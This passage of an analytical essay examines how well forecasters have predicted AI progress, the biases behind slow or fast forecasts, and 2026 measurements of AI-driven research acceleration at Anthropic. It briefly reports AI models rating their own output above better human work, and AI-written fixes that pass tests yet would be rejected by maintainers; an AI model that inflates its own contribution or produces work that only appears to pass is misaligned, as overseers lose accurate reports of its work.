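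She listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do in 2026, including writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She expected about four of the five predictions to hold, which implies roughly a 20% chance that each would be wrong. After the Riemann proof, 20% looks much too low for the mathematics paper.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

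Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

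Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help novices in a biology laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

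| Share of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result with AI corresponds to four people out of 77, and the median forecast to about 21. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it does rule out one as large as most forecasters expected. The AI Digest's forecasters made the opposite mistake on a related question, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high" by the end of 2025, which it did. OpenAI was judging how much help its models could give, whereas Active Site watched beginners try to use such help in hands-on work.

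Superforecasters predicted less change than the experts on hydrogen, carbon capture and laboratory work, where progress depended on factories, equipment or human skill, and they were more accurate. They also predicted less change on AI benchmarks, but there they were less accurate. This record therefore supports each side on one of the questions they disagreed about in METR's 2025 pilot: the experts on whether AI research will speed up, and the superforecasters on whether the world's energy use could double or halve within a year. There are too few cases to be confident of either conclusion.

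The best-known failed forecasts are about driverless cars. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin and a safety monitor in each. Driverless cars are difficult partly because they have to be very reliable. A taxi that finished 80% of its trips safely would be useless, but 80% is the higher of the two success rates at which METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete. METR doesn't report the length at 99% because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

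Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 failed too. Almost a year after that deadline, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. This was wrong for the software industry as a whole but much closer inside Anthropic. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure already held there, and a year later Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The LEAP panelist who called the forecast a dud was right about the deadline, but for Anthropic the forecast was at most about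 a year too early.

Some people who follow AI closely also thought that 2025 might bring a larger jump than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Progress still sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. *AI 2027* also predicted moderately faster progress than occurred, according to its authors' own grading.

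### Test scores and real work

AI has beaten forecasts most clearly on benchmarks, where tasks have definite right answers that a computer can check. METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. It expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

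Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and on companies' internal research tasks, at an 80% success rate. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best AI a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research tasks is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Google's is about nine minutes, or 177 times shorter.

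The size of this gap is uncertain. The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead, has not published comparable figures. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. But the gap would still be large even if the benchmark figure were several times too high.

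LEAP's panel was asked to forecast the time horizon benchmark itself, so its forecasts were wrong regardless of the gap. But because of the gap, someone who underestimated AI's score on tidy programming tasks may still be right about how long it will be before AI can run a research project.

### Extrapolating a trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

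Much of these rules' success came from the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of dangerous weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been very wrong for AI benchmarks. The comparison also covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show how well extrapolation would have done on the four about AI.

Extrapolation also requires choosing a trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. A LEAP panelist who started from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would have forecast about 3.4 hours by the end of the year using the seven-month doubling time, or 6.4 hours using the four-month one. The median expert forecast about 3.4 hours, in line with the older, slower trend.

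Forecasters who expected AI to improve at a constant pace missed an acceleration. This bears more directly on takeoff than the rest of the record does, because a takeoff would be a much larger acceleration. But progress can also speed up because companies spend more or find a better training method, without AI contributing much to its own improvement. Greenblatt's example also shows that expecting a jump can be as misleading as expecting none.

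### Accuracy and views about the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks, including risks from AI. Adopting the views of the most accurate short-run forecasters would therefore have made little difference to the long-run estimates. Parry and colleagues also found only small differences between accurate forecasters and the rest in the laboratory study. The forecasters who came closest to the trial's results gave a 0.18% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

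Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores depend on trends that everyone can see, but forecasts of how long takeoff will last depend on beliefs about whether experiments need scarce chips and whether AI can learn to choose good research ideas. Someone who forecasts scores well may have no special insight into either question.

The few forecasts that come closer to takeoff are also hard to score, because very different low probabilities get similar scores when the event doesn't happen. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading experts in every field. Neither had happened by early December. If the first still hasn't happened by the end of the year, her 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. A 1% forecast of the same event would score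 0.0001, and a 20% forecast would score 0.04. All three are good scores, even though the highest forecast is twenty times the lowest.

The next large group of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be a much worse miss for the superforecasters than the Olympiad was, but it would not show how quickly AI would improve afterward.

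## Biases that could make forecasts too slow

LEAP's median expert expected AI's time horizon to grow much more slowly than it has. This error resembles exponential growth bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Most people underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows by a constant percentage. If the bias affects AI experts as strongly as it affects students in experiments, they could expect too slow a takeoff however much they know about AI.

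### Exponential growth bias

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971, then rises to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so if the trend continues, it will reach 22,026 in 1980. Most people guess a far lower number.

In 1975, Wagenaar and another colleague, Sagaria, found that a simple formula describes the guesses. When a quantity really multiplies by e^b each year, people extrapolate as if it multiplied by:

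α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account, and α is a constant that differs from person to person. Both are 1 for someone with no bias. For most people in the 1975 experiments, β was about 0.20 when they saw the growth as numbers and about 0.04 when they saw it as a graph. If α is 1, someone with a β of 0.20 expects the index to grow by 22% a year instead of 172% and predicts about 400 for 1980, while someone with a β of 0.04 predicts about 180.

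Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that people don't extrapolate exponential trends any better when they see more of the data. People seem to settle on a growth factor that is too small and apply it consistently.

The exact values from this period may be unreliable, since Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls one of the field's most cited early studies seriously flawed. But later experiments have repeatedly found the same error. In 2009, Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked people how much an economy would grow in total at a given yearly rate. The correct answer was 239%, which is what 5% a year produces over 25 years. Econlib (2009) reports that about 90% of participants guessed too low, and that only 10–15% guessed between half and double the correct figure.

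During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists could test people who saw exponential growth in the news every day. For *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele surveyed 227 people in March 2020, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities. They told participants that a country had 974 infections and asked how many it would have in 30 days. They gave half the participants the daily growth rate and the others the doubling time.

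| Speed of growth | Correct answer | Median guess from growth rate | Median guess from doubling time | Guesses too low, from growth rate | Guesses too low, from doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |

The error was much larger when growth was faster, while describing growth in doubling times made it much smaller. Knowing about the bias wasn't enough to avoid it, since more than four fifths of the students thought most other participants had guessed too low. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, also offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, and found that what they would pay had little to do with how much the help would benefit them.

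The Swiss students also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele's first analysis of the data, compares each student's estimate with the difference between their guesses for fast and slow growth. Among those who answered this question first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave an estimate smaller than that difference, so they underestimated the effect of slowing growth even by their own numbers. A takeoff would also change the speed of growth, but the students considered only a slowdown, not an acceleration.

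### How far the bias could affect AI experts

Small changes to a question can reduce the bias considerably. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. When participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days, they underestimated the growth by 46%, putting too many cases in the first three days and too few in the last two. A three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected such guesses. In the last study, everyone knew the doubling time and forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who had to write down an estimate for every third day gave final forecasts 2.7 times as high as those of participants who estimated only the final number.

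People also extrapolate exponential growth better when the series is inverted so that it falls, for example by showing how much petrol a dollar buys instead of a rising price level. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, the best quarter of those who predicted a future value got it about right, and the median student took more than half of the exponent into account. Students asked when the series would reach a given level did even better.

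Logarithmic charts, which show steady exponential growth as a straight line, seem to help for a similar reason. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people made guesses from graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most on ordinary axes late in the epidemic, and were close to the truth in some conditions with a logarithmic axis.

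People who forecast AI for a living mostly see its progress as doubling times and logarithmic charts, the formats in which the bias is smallest. Expertise may also reduce the bias. According to Econlib, the experts in the 2009 study underestimated growth less than other participants did, although Lammers and colleagues cite research in which people with good mathematical skills or relevant experience still showed the bias. AI researchers are probably less biased than law students guessing from a daily growth rate, but they are probably not immune.

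Many questions about takeoff don't require compounding a growth rate, however. AI Impacts asked for the probability of vastly better AI within two years. Economists forecast yearly growth rates, and someone with a severe bias can still write down 3.5%. They would go wrong only when working out how rich the country would be in 2050. The bias is most likely to matter when people forecast the level of something that is growing fast, such as a time horizon, or try to picture a feedback loop. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. None of these experiments tested that kind of growth.

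### Trend damping

Trend damping is the tendency to forecast that a trend will flatten more than the data imply. It can affect linear trends too, so difficulty with compound growth can't fully explain it. The usual explanation was anchoring, in which people start from the last known value and adjust too little. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested this explanation in three online experiments.

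In the first experiment, participants saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and clicked where they expected the next eight values to be. For the 662 people in the analysis, forecasts of accelerating sales fell further below the trend the further ahead they looked. But their forecasts were above the trend when growth was already slowing sharply. In the next experiment, 243 paid participants did the same task with straight lines. They forecast too little growth for steep lines and too much for shallow ones. Anchoring can't explain the forecasts that were too high, because someone who adjusts too little from the last value always stops short of the trend.

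People also gave higher forecasts for the same graph when the other graphs in the session were steep. But 965 people who each saw only one graph made similar errors, so the mixture of graphs wasn't the only cause. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people form a sense from experience of how fast things normally grow, and shift their forecasts towards it.

An older study by Gideon Keren supports this. Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups forecast slower growth than the trend implied, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, fell short of it by much less.

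If AI forecasters work the same way, a company researcher who sees models improve every few months and an economist who has seen 2% growth throughout their career could draw different forecasts from the same chart, even if neither miscalculates. This may partly explain why company researchers find fast progress more plausible than academics do, but it doesn't show whose experience is the better guide.

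There is also a good reason to damp trends, since most do flatten. Populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies often level off as they run out of room or resources, even though their early growth looks exponential. Harvey and Reimers point to two forecasting competitions, one with 1,001 real data series and the other with 3,003, in which damping the trend made statistical forecasts more accurate at longer range. In an experiment where the trend never flattens, damping counts as an error even though it usually works.

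Damping is therefore a sensible default for someone who knows only the shape of a curve, but knowing what drives the curve allows a better forecast. AI progress could flatten because chips or data are scarce or because ideas get harder to find, and it could steepen if AI does more of the research. A forecaster who expects it to flatten for one of these reasons is taking a position on takeoff that others can dispute, unlike one who might reach the same number by flattening every curve out of habit.

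### Two trends and one forecast

LEAP's time-horizon questions show how hard it is to tell these apart. On 20 April 2026, with 8.4 months of the year left, the 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The older doubling time of seven months and the newer one of four months give:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours matches the older trend, so panelists probably compounded correctly but used a growth rate that later measurements suggest was out of date.

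The match doesn't prove that they reasoned this way, because other methods give similar numbers. Someone who believed in the four-month trend but extended it in a straight line would take the 0.75 hours gained in the past four months, add that amount for every four months to come, and reach 3.1 hours. Someone who believed in the four-month trend but expected it to flatten could also arrive at 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median member of the public, who presumably follows METR's work less closely than the experts do, forecast 3 hours, which is simply double the starting value. The experts probably didn't apply the 1975 students' β of 0.20 to the four-month trend, because that would have produced a forecast of only 2 hours.

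The starting value and the doubling time may not be compatible, because METR revised its set of tasks after it published the seven-month figure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven AI systems that METR measured on both versions, and finds that each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If that held for the whole trend, the doubling time would fall from seven months to about 5.8, and the forecast for the end of the year would be 4.1 hours. The 1.2 estimate is based on too few systems to be reliable, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

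Reliance on an outdated trend can't explain the panel's longer forecast. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, but under the older trend of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in September 2027. By the middle of 2030, that trend implies 7.2 doublings and a horizon of about 220 hours. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes only 2.4 doublings, so the median expert expected about a third as many doublings as the older trend implies. The median member of the public gave an even later date, 2037.

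A third is not far above the β of 0.20 in the early experiments, so this could be exponential growth bias. But the panelists had to give a year, not a level, and Timmers and Wagenaar's students made smaller errors when they had to say when something would happen, at least with falling series. The panelists may instead have believed that AI would struggle to become reliable on long tasks. Their answers clearly imply that the trend will flatten, but we can't tell why from the numbers alone.

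### Base rates

Forecasters without a good model of a process often start from its base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in similar cases. This works well as long as the process stays much the same. LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems almost exactly matched the historical rate of one solution in 25 years, but AI solved one within about 15 months.

A base rate adjusts slowly when the underlying rate changes. Suppose breakthroughs in some field used to come once every 25 years, and AI makes them come once a year on average. After the first year at the new pace, the record contains two breakthroughs in 26 years. A forecaster who averages over the whole record would put the chance of another in the next year at 7%, but the true chance is 63%.

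For takeoff itself, the record is even less useful. A traditional formula, Laplace's rule of succession, says that after n trials without a success, the chance of success in the next trial is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Takeoff starts from human-level AI, so none of the 70 years since researchers founded the field of AI counts as a failed trial. A forecaster who treated them as 70 failed trials and applied Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a takeoff at about 1.4% a year. With no trials, the rule gives 50%, which reflects only a lack of evidence.

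Forecasters can instead borrow a base rate from something similar. Electricity and computers suggest that a takeoff would take decades to transform the economy. The speed with which AI has recently gone from failing a test to beating most people on it suggests a much faster transformation. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the disagreement is over which one more closely resembles a takeoff. Relying on base rates becomes a bias only when forecasters use the most familiar comparison without asking whether it fits.

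Karger and colleagues could hide the historical data in their survey of economists from a random half of participants. If that half gave higher forecasts for rapid AI progress than the other half, then showing the data had lowered the forecasts.

### Small probabilities

Most people rarely have to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and their answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. Bouchard, who criticised LEAP's question about rapid progress, cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed the chances of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

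A percentage scale invites round numbers such as 1% or 5%, which are very high for a very rare event, while a list of rare events suggests that the right answer is tiny. It isn't clear that either format reveals what people really think. One of LEAP's researchers replied to Bouchard that this problem is specific to measuring very low probabilities and separate from the wider question of how wording affects answers, and that LEAP runs its own tests of wording.

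If this effect mattered in the AI Impacts surveys, it would make forecasts look too fast. Those surveys asked for percentages, so a researcher who thinks a two-year takeoff is almost impossible might still write 1% or 5%. A median of 10% is probably too high for the answer format to change much. The effect could be large for the superforecasters in METR's pilot, whose median for each extreme event was under 0.5%. They might really believe 0.4% or 0.004%, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preparations.

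Sarma and colleagues report that how a question is framed can also move the forecast date of AGI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast after ChatGPT came out.

### Biases towards fast forecasts

People who build fast-takeoff scenarios have biases too. One is that a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion was only one of many ways in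 which relations could break down.

*AI 2027* describes a long chain of specific events. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may think the whole story is far more likely than that. But a takeoff could be fast in many other ways, so the probability of a fast takeoff is higher than the probability of *AI 2027*.

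Models have a similar problem, because they include only the delays their makers thought of. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, became slower once the project counted the time needed to train new models. Modellers can also overlook things that speed research up, but imagining a plan working is usually easier than listing everything that could delay it.

Selective memory can also exaggerate how slow past forecasts were. Many people who follow AI know how badly forecasters underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark in 2022, but fewer will remember that the same forecasters were nearly right about the two image benchmarks. Someone who recalls only the surprises will conclude that AI forecasts are always too slow, and may overcorrect.

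Corrections can also overshoot. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, the median student who learned that infections doubled every eight days guessed too high. Harvey and Reimers' participants overestimated trends that were already levelling off, so people might also overestimate AI progress if it began to slow. The participants also gave higher forecasts when a graph showed profits than when it showed losses, possibly because they hoped for good news. People who badly want powerful AI could overestimate its progress for the same reason, while those who fear it might underestimate its progress.

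Finally, people choose whether to write scenarios, and few would spend months modelling a fast takeoff unless they already thought it plausible. Selection can matter a great deal. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, people at conferences on general AI were far more confident about takeoff than the most-cited AI authors. Agreement among scenario writers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although they may still be right, since people may work on a subject because they have understood something about it that others have missed.

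### Telling bias from disagreement

A biased forecaster and one with good reasons to expect a slow takeoff may give the same forecast, but they should react differently when someone changes the question. None of the experiments above tested AI forecasters, and surveys and old forecasts offer only indirect checks for bias.

If exponential growth bias is at work, forecasts should be furthest below the truth for the quantities that grow fastest, as they were in the Swiss experiment. The worst misses in AI forecasts were also on tests where scores rose fastest, but an unbiased forecaster would produce the same pattern. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to double or to grow eightfold, and someone sensibly predicts a fourfold increase. The forecast will be too low whenever the quantity grows eightfold and too high whenever it doubles. A fair test therefore has to sort the questions by how fast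 each quantity was growing before the forecast, as the experiments did.

By that standard, the MATH forecasts are poor evidence of bias. Researchers had published the benchmark only a few months before the contest, so forecasters had hardly any trend to misread. They failed to foresee an acceleration, a different mistake from failing to compound a known growth rate. The time-horizon forecasts are a better test because METR had published a clear trend. The experts' forecast for the next eight months showed no error in compounding the older trend, but their forecast for 2030 fell far below it.

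Another check is to have panelists write down a horizon for every seven months up to 2030 before they give their 2030 forecast, much as Lammers and colleagues' participants worked through infections in steps. If bad arithmetic held down the 2030 forecast, the steps should raise it. If panelists expect progress to slow for reasons they can state, the steps should change little, and the intermediate figures should show when they expect the slowdown to begin. LEAP could run this experiment by giving the steps to a random half of its panel. Showing people a longer history is a weaker test, because Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra data points left the bias in place.

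The most informative results so far come from asking people to assume that AI progress is fast. If experts expect a slow takeoff only because they underestimate AI progress, this assumption should close most of the gap between their forecasts and a fast takeoff. It closed part of the gap for AI research, where the experts in METR's pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not once AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained doubtful. It closed very little of the gap for the economy, since economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects.

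This counts strongly against the idea that economists forecast slow growth because they can't extrapolate AI's progress up to 2030. Two other biases remain possible. Economists may anchor on past growth rates, whatever they assume about AI. They may also accept rapid progress until 2030 but then assume, out of habit, that it slows, so that the AI they imagine in 2045 is hardly better than the AI in the scenario. Asking them to assume that AI is already vastly superhuman in 2031 would distinguish these two biases. If their growth forecasts then jumped, they had been assuming that AI's progress would slow. If the forecasts stayed near 3.5%, the explanation would have to be how they think about the economy.

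## Measurements inside AI companies and the economy

The fast-takeoff models start from the point where AI does all or nearly all AI research, and no company is known to have reached it. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But if the feedback loop is real, partial automation should already be making AI progress somewhat faster. Measurements from the second half of 2026 suggest that it is, at least at one company and on tasks with clear measures of success. It is much harder to tell whether the speed-up will sustain itself.

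### How METR measures time horizons

METR usually measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model six tries at every task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

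A time horizon therefore measures how hard a task AI can manage, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. It also doesn't have an even chance at each task whose length matches its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

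The professionals are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer long enough to test the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks for their November update, which gave the doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold every year. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 500 hours, the length of a three-month project, in early 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolated similarly from earlier data and got mid-2028 for projects that take several months.

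The trend has become steeper than the one METR (2026) reported in January, when it put the doubling time over its whole record at about six and a half months. But a constant doubling time, however short, means steady exponential growth, whereas an explosive feedback loop should make doubling times keep shrinking. In 2025, METR had already suggested a doubling time of about four months for recent models, so the latest figure is only weak evidence of such a loop.

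ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found a possible bias in the trend, but outsiders can't test for it. If METR hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

Much of the public evidence also depends on METR alone. Costa audited a sample of 71 published measurements of AI progress up to August 2026 and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. A flaw in the programme's tasks would affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations of the trend.

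### Judgement and research taste

Most of METR's tasks have results that a computer can check, and companies can train models most easily on tasks of this kind. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated in the same way.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

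Other evidence on research taste is more favourable. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI has predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. They also describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas for research, tested them and wrote up the results. A paper it produced got through peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

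This matters for takeoff because a company whose AI can pick out the most promising experiments can make faster progress with the same chips. So far, AI has sometimes predicted well which ideas will work but has designed no tests that METR found useful. If anything, this is the reverse of what two of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected, which was that AI would easily come up with ideas but struggle to reject the bad ones.

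Predicting whether an idea will work is also only part of research taste, which includes deciding which problems are worth working on. Picking the next experiment and picking a research direction may be quite different skills.

Hong's tests at Epoch AI were closer to ordinary research work. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

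When the average score is 82% but no task is up to standard, the work can save less time than it seems to. Finding and fixing the weak fifth of a report may take an employee most of the time that writing the whole report would have taken.

### Anthropic's automation figures

Favaro and Wright of Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, but they give March as the starting month.

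The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be biased. Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people. Rating who led a piece of work is a different task from rating its quality, but a model could still overrate AI's contribution. If Anthropic used the same rater throughout, the change over time is probably more reliable than the level, because a constant bias would affect the early figures too.

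*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extrapolates the trend. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has nearly automated it by the end of that year. The projection extends about half a year of data by more than a year. It also assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, which many sceptics dispute.

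Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how much faster research has become. Under Amdahl's law, the most that research could speed up if AI did 26% of the work instantly is:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

The limit is higher if people can move to the remaining tasks and their extra work there partly makes up for what AI can't do. With the value Tadepalli uses for this, the limit is about 2.2 times. Both figures leave out AI's help with the other 74% of the work, so the true speed-up could be larger. It could also be smaller if AI mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

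### More code and faster research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

A simple model shows why eight times the code is worth less than eight times the research. Suppose research depends on coding and on other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results, and that a share s of a researcher's time goes to coding. One standard way to combine them is:

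research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

If coding takes up half of research time and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. If coding takes up a quarter of research time, the same increase in code gives about 1.7 times as much research.

Suppose instead that every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code. If coding took half of researchers' time and then became instant, they could do twice as much of everything else, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code therefore means that extra code can partly replace other work, that coding used to take far more than half the time, or that much of the new code adds little. One reader of Kwa's post favoured the last explanation. The reader reported that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as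 often as before.

The share of code that AI writes is no better a guide to how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But if coding takes a quarter of researchers' time and nothing else changes, even AI that wrote all the code instantly would speed up research by only a third.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. METR's research notes from March 2026 report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

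Research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can do. Suppose AI already does every task that takes a person up to ten hours, and its horizon then doubles to twenty. If tasks between ten and twenty hours take up only 5% of a researcher's time, the doubling saves at most 5% of that time. The next doubling might save far more if most of the remaining work comes in longer projects, so a smooth trend in time horizons could produce an uneven trend in research speed.

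### Experiments on researchers' speed

METR has tried to measure the speed-up directly by having developers submit tasks and deciding at random whether they may use AI on each one. This worked less well as AI improved, because developers stopped submitting tasks they would hate to do by hand. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is.

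People's estimates of how much faster they work don't necessarily measure how much more value they produce. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value to a worker's team or managers. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but the team may have needed only two.

In a pilot in November 2026, METR avoided the problem with unwanted tasks by giving everyone AI and the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

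This is a large gain from switching to a model released only a few months later. But the pilot used a single task, and the speed of a script is easy to measure, so AI can try many changes and keep the ones that work. The result also doesn't show how much AI helps in total, because nobody worked without it. If METR repeats the experiment with each new model on several kinds of task, it could show whether the gains are growing.

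### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of an acceleration comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

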